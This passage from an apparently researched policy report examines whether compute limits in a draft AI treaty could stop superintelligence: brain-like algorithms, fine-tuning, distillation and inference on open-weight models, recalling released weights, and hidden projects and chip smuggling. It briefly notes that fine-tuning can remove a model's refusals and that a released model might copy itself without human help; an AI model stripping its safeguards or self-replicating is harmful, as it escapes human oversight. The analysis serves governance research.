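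Nobody has found that core. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes argues that if one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation with the abilities of a real cortex, but existing simulations fall far short of that. He argues that such a method could exist even though nobody has found it with so much money at stake, because a problem can stay open for a long time and still have a short answer. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, so the comparison now also suggests that AI could shorten the search.

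Byrnes guesses that the new method would need 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this would be 2 × 10^22. He thinks that one gaming graphics card might be enough, given many months, but that researchers would more likely use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At 40% utilisation, two weeks on ten H100s gives

10 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 1.2 × 10^6 ≈ 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

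The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not require the owner to register ten chips, because its limit is 16. The run would not need approval either, because monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP.

Such a project would suit a small team. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. He thinks that once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work and at most about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, the same progress takes developers millions of person-years.

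Byrnes expects such a short interval because of how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early, but it is unclear how far it can get beyond what people already know. Brain-like AI would have to work nearly everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty would be in reaching human-level understanding. Until then, hardly anyone would pay attention to it, because language models would be better at almost everything. After that, developers could add artificial neurons, run the system faster and make copies.

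Byrnes tends to say that the new method is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but puts little weight on these numbers. He expects that once people know how it works, tens of thousands of actors will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

### The compute of a human lifetime

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how much computation a brain does. The method he trusts most counts the electrical pulses that brain cells send each other through synapses, the connections between them. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 pulses a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 pulses a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each pulse, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to match a brain.

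Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the total is

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

The draft treaty would forbid training above this same level. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and none of the four that give numbers sets a lower limit. One prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. A run of 10^24 FLOP is also fairly cheap. A reply under *Foom & Doom 1* puts the cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025 at about $200,000, which implies about $700,000 for 10^24.

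Other estimates of the brain's speed give very different totals. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes calls 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound. The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers puts the speed at 10^21 or more, an estimate that Byrnes disputes in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*. The last column of the table shows how long the largest cluster that the treaty allows outside monitored facilities would take to reach each total.

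| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Source | Total over 30 years | Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end | 10^22 FLOP | 18 days |
| 10^14 | Byrnes, upper bound | 10^23 FLOP | 6 months |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, central estimate | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end | 10^26 FLOP | 500 years |
| 10^21 | Dettmers | 10^30 FLOP | 5 million years |

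Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second. But even within his main range, the total compute could be a hundred times higher or lower than the treaty's ceiling.

### Why 10^24 FLOP is neither a minimum nor a forecast

A computer could need much less than 10^24 FLOP, because it doesn't have to work the way a brain does. Carlsmith warns that his methods don't reveal the smallest possible amount. Byrnes gives the example of software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 with a 3-megahertz processor. One programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster than the console. Rougher imitations ran the same games on 25-megahertz computers. Byrnes suspects that a sensible program could do the brain's work with perhaps a hundredth of the compute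 needed to simulate its cells, though he doesn't justify that number.

A developer could also need much more compute, because the calculation leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that a human baby benefits from. A June 2026 essay, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues that shows how much people rely on prior knowledge in a new task. When the researchers altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters, the time people needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Some of that knowledge comes from childhood, but evolution supplied drives such as curiosity and pain, which steer what a child learns. A developer would have to design or search for substitutes for these drives.

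The genome limits how much evolution can have contributed, since it has only about 3 billion letters, most of which have nothing to do with the brain. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the important settings by trial and error.

The calculation also covers only one successful training run. If a team needed 100 full-length runs to get the method right, it would use 10^26 FLOP and spend about $70 million, although no single run would exceed the treaty's ceiling. At Byrnes's figure of 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP per run, 100 runs would cost about $300,000. The cost of repeated runs therefore rules out most small groups if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, but hardly any if Byrnes is right.

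FLOP may be the wrong thing to count. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which in practice is often harder to provide than FLOP. Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, thinks training human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics processors for this reason. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of information, then raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of people who had memorised thousands of books. That is too much for one gaming card, but ten H100s have 800 gigabytes of memory between them.

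Compute without the right method clearly isn't enough. Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much compute as Carlsmith's central estimate for a human lifetime, and training GPT-4 took 20 times as much, but neither model could do everything a person can. The brain calculation suggests only that a method as good as the brain's could fit under the treaty's ceiling.

### Is there room for a much better method?

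In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a 2023 reply to MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Cannell argues that AI researchers already know the main principles of learning, and that intelligence depends mostly on training compute. He sees the human brain as an ordinary primate brain that gets about ten times as much training because it is larger and has a longer childhood. He expects human-level AI to take about as much compute as GPT-4, and superintelligence to take far more. His *Brain Efficiency* adds that if the brain is close to the practical limits of physics, matching it would use up most of the possible improvement, leaving little room for a sudden leap.

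*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's analysis of how much energy the brain needs to do its work. Other critics pointed out in reply to Cannell that a developer with enough electricity could build an artificial brain the size of a factory, however efficient the human brain is.

Cannell's view would only partly reassure a regulator. He estimates that a human brain uses 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over 30 years, and the treaty's ceiling falls in the middle of that range. A method as efficient as the brain could therefore produce human-level AI legally. But superintelligence would need far more hardware, which inspectors could look for.

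The essay on sample efficiency raises a different objection, that unfair comparisons explain most of the gap between how much data people and language models need. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while leading language models train on tens of trillions, and many people take this as a sign that the brain has a much better method. But a child also learns from years of sight, sound and touch. The brain also has about 150 trillion synapses, and larger networks need less data to learn the same thing.

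AI systems can also learn from less data, but usually by using more compute. EfficientZero V2, for example, gets only about two hours of play on each Atari game. It builds a model of the game, uses it to plan, and keeps re-analysing its earlier play. Its average score is higher than a human's, but people beat it on 11 of 26 games. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100, while a human scored about 70,000.

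The essay concludes that training human-level AI would probably take at least 1,000 times the compute of the best consumer graphics card, so compute governance is unlikely to become irrelevant. But at the speed Byrnes gives for a high-end gaming card, 1,000 cards equal only about 84 H100s. That many chips would break the treaty's limit of 16, but Scher and colleagues expect serious difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100.

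Byrnes answered in the comments that his estimate rests mainly on how much computation the brain does, and only slightly on how little data it uses. He added that nearly all the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent. This is a good reply to the point about sensory data, but not to the one about the brain's size. He also challenged anyone to name an existing method that could spend the equivalent of 18 years in video games and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author thought it about 60% likely that a vastly larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person after two years of varied driving experience, though nobody has tried it.

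### Does the history of AI count against it?

Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains in efficiency appeared only in large training runs. One respondent to Byrnes pointed out that several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, have matched the Transformer but not clearly beaten it. They may all have run into the same obstacle.

Byrnes answers that we can learn little about one learning method from the history of another, and that even the Transformer and the older LSTM improve with compute at different rates. He also draws support from the Transformer's history, estimating in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better learning algorithms have made it only about ten times more efficient since 2018. He takes this as a sign that once researchers have the right basic design, they soon get most of the efficiency it can offer. If the same were true of a brain-like method,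 it would need little further work. He admits that this is not strong evidence.

Both sides draw conclusions from very few cases. The history covers variations on deep learning, so it can't rule out a large jump from a different approach, but it suggests that such jumps are rare. The Transformer was the biggest of the past decade, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Byrnes expects a method that doesn't exist yet to cut it by a factor of 1,000 in small runs.

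### Would large developers get there first?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt bases his reply to *Foom & Doom 1* on the observation that new technologies usually work badly at first. An early version of a brain-like method would use compute inefficiently, so the developers with the largest clusters would be the first to get useful results. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also doubts that the step from human level to superintelligence would be small. By his estimate, AlphaZero-style systems need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled Go player to far above the best players.

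In another reply under the post, a commenter argues that evolution improves a brain in small steps, each useful by itself, so the brain's method may consist of many separate inventions, perhaps 20. In that case, researchers who had found half of them would already have results to show.

Byrnes accepts that early versions would work worse, but thinks outsiders wouldn't notice them because a system with half the pieces would still be less useful than a language model. He also doubts that large developers would reach human level first. He writes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that far more people experiment on small clusters than on huge ones, so a university group with a promising method might well get it to human level on its own machines before anyone adapted it to run on thousands of chips.

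Greenblatt's account seems more likely in today's industry because the largest companies adopt promising methods quickly. For example, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became a central part of training at every leading developer during 2025, according to a comment on the sample efficiency essay. If a small group published a method that showed signs of working, these companies would probably soon try it at a much larger scale.

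Suppose the first working version of a new method is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and so takes 10^27 FLOP to train. Without a ban, a large company could train it, and governments could see what it did. With a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, nobody could legally train it until researchers had made the method 1,000 times more efficient. That would take 6.3 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year and 3 years if it fell tenfold, though a new method might improve at a very different rate. The ban would delay the first legal version, but many groups could afford to train that version when it arrived.

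### What follows for a ban

If Byrnes is right, a compute limit would fail even if everyone obeyed it, and lowering it would hardly help. One high-end gaming card running at full speed for a year performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A limit low enough to stop Byrnes's scenario would therefore have to cover home computers, and people had bought about 130,000 cards of that model by early 2023. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They concede that their agreement "would not be robust" if a different way of building AI succeeded.

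This is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips. Governments would ban work that advances towards superintelligence, and could extend the ban to new approaches that looked promising. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods. They could therefore stop a brain-like run of 10^24 FLOP in a declared facility because its method was new, even if its size was legal.

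Scher and colleagues consider this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. That estimate covers people who could advance AI as it exists now, but a brain-like method might come from a neuroscientist or someone else whose work no government considers dangerous.

Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to restrict research on small models that discussing it is a waste of time. He recalls that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the courts found the controls unconstitutional. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers he fears most, because they can present their alternatives as safer.

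A compute limit would still be useful if language models become dangerous before anyone finds a better method. Byrnes is confident that language models will never become dangerous, but this is one of his weaker claims. He expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like programming software, but they have since helped solve famous problems in mathematics. They could also help find the better method, although the leading models did badly when Epoch AI tested whether they could invent a training technique.

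### What would make it more or less likely

Byrnes's full scenario seems unlikely in the next few years because it requires all of the following: a low-compute method exists, someone finds it, it needs little compute from the start, and the last stage of development is short. The brain is good evidence only that such a method can exist. A more modest version is more plausible, in which a new method reduces the compute needed for human-level AI to around 10^24 FLOP after some years of work on large clusters. That would still defeat most of the proposed limits.

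A regulator should worry more if a system that is not a language model learned many unrelated tasks on a few chips, from about as much experience as a person gets. Driving and the Atari games that EfficientZero V2 still fails at would be good tests. A regulator should also worry if a new method improved more than the Transformer with every increase in compute, even in small experiments, or if a theory of the cortex led to a simulation that did something useful. If AI systems began to invent better training methods than people do, any estimate of how long the search will take would be out of date.

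Regulators could worry less if new designs kept matching the Transformer without beating it, or if methods that learn from little data kept needing more compute. Byrnes says language models will never, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If one did, he would be wrong about their limits and his scenario would be less urgent, but only because large training runs would have produced the danger first.

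Years without any sign of a new method would be only weak evidence against Byrnes's view, since he expects the method to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. They would be stronger evidence against Greenblatt's version, in which large developers would have results to show at least a year before the method became dangerous.

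## Can a small group build on an existing model instead of training its own?

A small group can already build on open-weight models, and most compute limits do little to stop it. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 29 years at 40% utilisation. Anyone can download the trained model for free, then fine-tune it, train it on a stronger model's outputs or run it for longer on each problem. Unlike Byrnes's scenario, none of this requires a scientific discovery. But the group would be some months behind the leading developers, and could run the best models only on a small scale, if at all.

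### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 with the usual 1% of its original training compute would take 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about three and a half months on 16 H100s. Heavier reinforcement learning, at the 3.75% used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would take about 13 months on the same chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for the first run and forbid the second, because it limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP.

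Memory may be a tighter constraint than FLOP. Fine-tuning all the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, would require about 200 H100s for memory alone. Methods that adjust only a small share of the weights need far less memory.

The EU treats the same fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. If the original developer fine-tunes a model, the result is still part of the same model's life cycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Anyone else takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33 times the compute of the 1% run. A developer who exceeds it has duties only for the modification.

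The European Commission treats fine-tuning that uses a third of a model's original training compute as a sign that the model has changed significantly, but much smaller runs can change what a model can do. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) mentions institutions whose fine-tuning of open-weight models quickly had a material effect with far less compute than that.

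The rule also has a fallback limit for people who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold on Epoch AI's estimate, so the 1% run would exceed the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^22. Someone who knew the original compute could do nearly 60 times as much fine-tuning before becoming a provider as someone who had to use the fallback.

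### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student is often an existing open-weight model, so this training is a kind of fine-tuning and costs about as much as other fine-tuning.

Building on an existing model can bring large gains. Alibaba's own version of Qwen2.5-32B, tuned to follow instructions, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. This version was the same size and scored 62%, according to data collected by Epoch AI.

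Compute thresholds count little of what a student model gains from its teacher. The EU's total should include the compute the teacher uses to write its answers, since these are synthetic data, but it probably doesn't include the much larger amount used to train the teacher. An older legal analysis, Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a company that keeps its large teacher off the EU market and sells only the student there. It adds that the Commission could still classify the student as high-impact based on test results.

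New York came closest to regulating distilled models. Its RAISE Act originally covered any model a developer made by distilling a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment in March 2026 removed that clause and matched the definition to California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. Even the original clause would not have covered a small group, because the law applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute.

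A distilled model still depends on its teacher, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may be an example. US agencies allege that Moonshot trained K3 on data extracted from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, calls the allegation "asserted, and unshown", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In July, K3 scored 57 on a general index of AI ability and Fable 5 scored 60. But K3 did much worse in government tests of cyberattack ability by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in in 41 attempts, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

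The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. This is plausible, because the public versions of leading American models have safeguards against such requests, so a model trained on their outputs would have few examples to learn from. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3 came from distillation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3* and thinks its pre-training is further behind the leaders than its post-training.

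Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that people overrate distillation as the source of Chinese progress. It emphasizes training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring for reinforcement learning. Leading American companies pay very large sums for new environments, and competitors that trail them buy the same environments later at a steep discount. If this is right, a small group that could only distil would fall well short of Moonshot.

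### Longer inference

A model can also become more capable without further training if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but only 10^24 if it can use much more inference. These numbers are illustrative, and the amount of training that extra inference can replace surely varies by task. It should be largest where the model can check its own answers, as in much of programming, because extra attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones.

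Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code all leave out inference compute. Including it would be hard because a developer can total the training compute before release but can't know how much inference compute each user will use.

| Route | Typical extra training compute | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 1–4% of the original | Counts it for the original developer; others become providers only above a third | Counts it, but the heavier duties need $500 million in revenue | Requires approval above 10^22 FLOP and forbids it above 10^23 |
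| Distillation into an existing model | Similar to fine-tuning | Counts writing the examples, but probably not training the teacher | Has no separate clause | Limits the student's training |
| Longer inference | None | Does not count it | Does not count it | Does not count it |

Longer inference on a single task can be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two of which are open-weight models.

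The compute required is also small. A model performs about two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 10^19 FLOP to process 100 million tokens, a thousandth of the level at which the draft treaty would start to monitor training.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on an index that combines many tests, then found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This standard is lenient, because an open-weight model meets it by scoring higher than the closed model in only 5% of resampled versions of the data. If its central score has to be higher, the lag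 grows to six months.

Epoch AI's data also show that a model below a compute threshold can be almost as capable as one above it. Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, scored 148, while GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, scored 150. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. On these estimates, the EU would presume that GPT-5 poses systemic risk but not that Kimi K2.5 does.

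Newer figures are similar. In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the lag at 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared models up to December 2026 on a fixed index and found lags of roughly two to six months. His result for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

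Tests that developers cannot prepare for suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for cyberattacks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Four months is therefore probably too low an estimate for practical work, and four to ten is safer. These comparisons also miss some of the strongest closed models, which companies keep to themselves.

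Companies with large clusters train these open-weight models, so a ban on large training runs would also stop the supply of much better ones. A small group could still use everything developers had released before the ban.

Models that can run on a home computer are further behind. In 2025, Epoch AI looked at models that fit on one gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. It drew one trend line through the best of these models and another through the best models of any kind. On average, the first line trailed the second by about six or seven months on three measures of knowledge and reasoning, and by 12 months when people compared the models' answers and voted for the better one.

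Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer than on those tests. It also assumed that the model works with fairly short texts. Long reasoning takes up much more of the card's memory and leaves less room for the model, so a gaming card is least suitable for long, independent work such as a cyberattack on a large network.

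A newer comparison suggests that models that can run on small hardware still perform substantially worse than the best models. In Mozilla's September report, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model on a general index. The best open-weight model that fit on a single server was about 10 points behind, and the best that fit on a single graphics processor was 23 points behind.

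### Why nobody can take a released model back

Far more people can run a frontier model than can train one. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it. Training needs thousands of chips at once because it must process trillions of words in a few months, while a single running copy mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights. Inspectors who could easily find the training site might therefore miss the places that run the model.

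Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because nobody could verify that every copy was gone. Barnett, who works at MIRI, notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips and produces many saved intermediate versions. Thieves might have taken a copy before monitoring began, and the developer could make a secret copy more easily than an outsider could. A government that had deleted its model could not prove this to a rival.

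If governments banned a dangerous model after someone had trained it, they would have to control inference. While only the developer had the weights, inspectors could monitor its computers and watch for theft. If the developer had shared the weights with a limited group, governments might be able to keep them from spreading further, but they couldn't be sure. After a public release, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model. They could look for forbidden uses, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks this monitoring may be prohibitively difficult. If the model could also find computers and copy itself without human help, he thinks even shutting down the internet might not stop it.

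Ansari is more hopeful about controlling inference when a company runs the model. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, 15 could use commercial technology already in production. But none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model. The ratings of these methods don't cover home computers. Inference controls could therefore work fairly well for a model that people use through a company's website, but much less well for one they have downloaded.

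Governments would need to act before the weights of a dangerous model became public. If a capability first appeared in a closed model and open-weight developers caught up at their usual pace, governments would have four to ten months. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That is about 18 months for a law that only requires transparency and safety plans. An emergency order could be faster, but it would not bind developers in other countries.

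Barnett's plan would let people keep using today's models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. He defines that term broadly, to include any model that someone could modify to cause a catastrophe or to help build another model that would. Whether existing open-weight models meet this definition is a matter of judgement. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed AISI's whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and that Moonshot has since published the weights. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gives it initial access. That capability is serious in a model nobody can recall, but it is far from catastrophic.

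### How much a few chips can do

It is no longer safe to assume that the best open-weight models can run on "a few chips". Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes even in a compressed format. The largest cluster of H100s that could go unregistered under the draft treaty has 16 chips and 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could not hold the model. The makers of vLLM, a program for running AI models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so eight count as roughly 20 H100-equivalents, which is over the treaty's limit of 16. Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more chips.

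The treaty's limit on clusters would therefore cover the normal way of running K3, though its purpose is to prevent training. But that setup exceeds the limit only slightly, and smaller models will probably match K3 soon. The limit also applies to computing speed, while the main obstacle to running a large model is memory. A regulator worried about inference would need to limit both speed and memory.

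Large-scale inference is harder to hide. Barnett accepts that if a model becomes dangerous only with a lot of inference, running it may require a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. One run of 100 million tokens takes about 10^19 FLOP, so a million such runs take 10^25, as much as a training run at the EU's threshold. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 50 years to complete them. Renting the compute would cost about $46 million at AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2.

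A small group could therefore use a downloaded model for a few long attacks, but could not run thousands of AI researchers day and night. A single successful attack might still do great harm, and building a biological weapon might require only a few good answers from the model. Limiting hardware therefore protects much better against an AI research programme than against a single attack or a biological weapon.

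## What would a hidden AI project need, and could it be found?

A hidden AI project would need chips, electricity, money, skilled people and time, all of which leave traces. Inspectors would probably find a project big enough to compete with the leading developers. They could easily miss one with a few hundred chips, which is enough to exceed the lowest proposed limit.

### What a project needs and what inspectors can look for

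A 90-day training run at the EU's threshold requires about $100 million worth of chips and 2.3 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. It also requires a building, a team that knows how to train large models, and secrecy from everyone involved for several months.

| Need | Trace | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, customs and repair records | Manufacturers, distributors, customs officers |
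| Power and cooling | Grid connections, cooling equipment, waste heat | Electricity companies, satellite analysts |
| Money | Large payments, loans, gaps in accounts | Banks, auditors, tax authorities |
| Skilled people | Job changes, travel, sudden silence | Colleagues, former employers, intelligence services |
| Time | More chances for a leak or a mistake | Any of the above |

Skilled people may be the hardest of these to gather unnoticed. Barnett points out that few researchers can meaningfully advance the best AI, so a government might struggle to recruit the top ones without anyone noticing. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A hidden project would be harder to detect this way if AI could do the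 researchers' work.

The longer a project runs, the more likely it is to be found. Suppose inspectors have a 25% chance of discovering a project in any given year. They would have a 76% chance of finding it within five years, but only a 7% chance during a 90-day training run. A group that has to do years of original research is therefore much more likely to be found than one that repeats a published method, although both have to get chips first.

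### A company, a small state and a major power

A private group the size of a company could afford a project like this, but it would have to operate under some government's laws. The police can search its offices, a court can order its bank to hand over records, and its employees can resign and report it. It also can't threaten them with secrecy laws. The main danger is that nobody is looking for such a project, or that the group works in a country whose government doesn't object to it.

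A small state has more protection because it can classify a building, refuse entry to inspectors and imprison informers. Most national governments could also afford $100 million. But a small state almost certainly can't make advanced chips, so it has to import them, and most of the people it needs live abroad. Other countries can watch both the imports and the people. Barnett thinks governments could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, as long as those states don't hold too much hardware.

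A major power is the hardest case because it already has most of what a hidden project needs. It has large data centres, engineers with security clearances and military sites that no foreigner may enter, and China also makes some of its own AI chips. Barnett warns that a government that expects a ban might stockpile chips before signing, so inspectors would start with a wrong count. Even a government with no hidden AI project can't prove this to a rival without opening its secret military sites.

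On the other hand, foreign intelligence services watch major powers more closely than they watch anyone else. The Soviet Union learned a great deal about the Manhattan Project from spies inside it, despite the project's remote sites and strict secrecy. Journalists exposed China's secret laboratory for chipmaking machines, but by then its prototype had been working for most of a year, which is longer than many training runs would take.

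### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI compute is in places that inspectors could easily find. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Inspectors could cover most of the total by checking these companies' accounts and a few dozen large sites.

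The best evidence on the rest comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, which implies a world total of about 22 million. The largest AI data centre in June 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

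Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first started from indictments and press reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations. Epoch AI discounted them for errors, then assumed that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of all diversion, with a range from 10% to 80%. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but both calculations depend heavily on guesses about undetected diversion.

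An earlier search by the think tank CNAS (2025) also suggests a large market. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. In December 2024, sellers claimed to have about 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

These chips went to many different buyers, so they don't amount to one enormous hidden project. Selling them is also legal inside China, whose government had no reason to help enforce an American rule. If China joined a treaty and enforced it, smugglers would probably get far fewer chips through. But the chips already smuggled would remain, and Barnett notes that they lack the formal records investigators would normally use to trace them.

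### Why 1% matters more under a ban than in a race

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, write that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. They report that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the share at 98.5% and says that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

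This is a strong argument as long as the open projects keep advancing. With 98.5% of the compute, they would have about 66 times as much as the hidden project, and they would keep buying chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's total grew at the same rate and the hidden project could get no more chips, its share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.1% in three years. The hidden project could read the research that Plan A would require developers to publish, but good methods would only partly make up for having so little compute.

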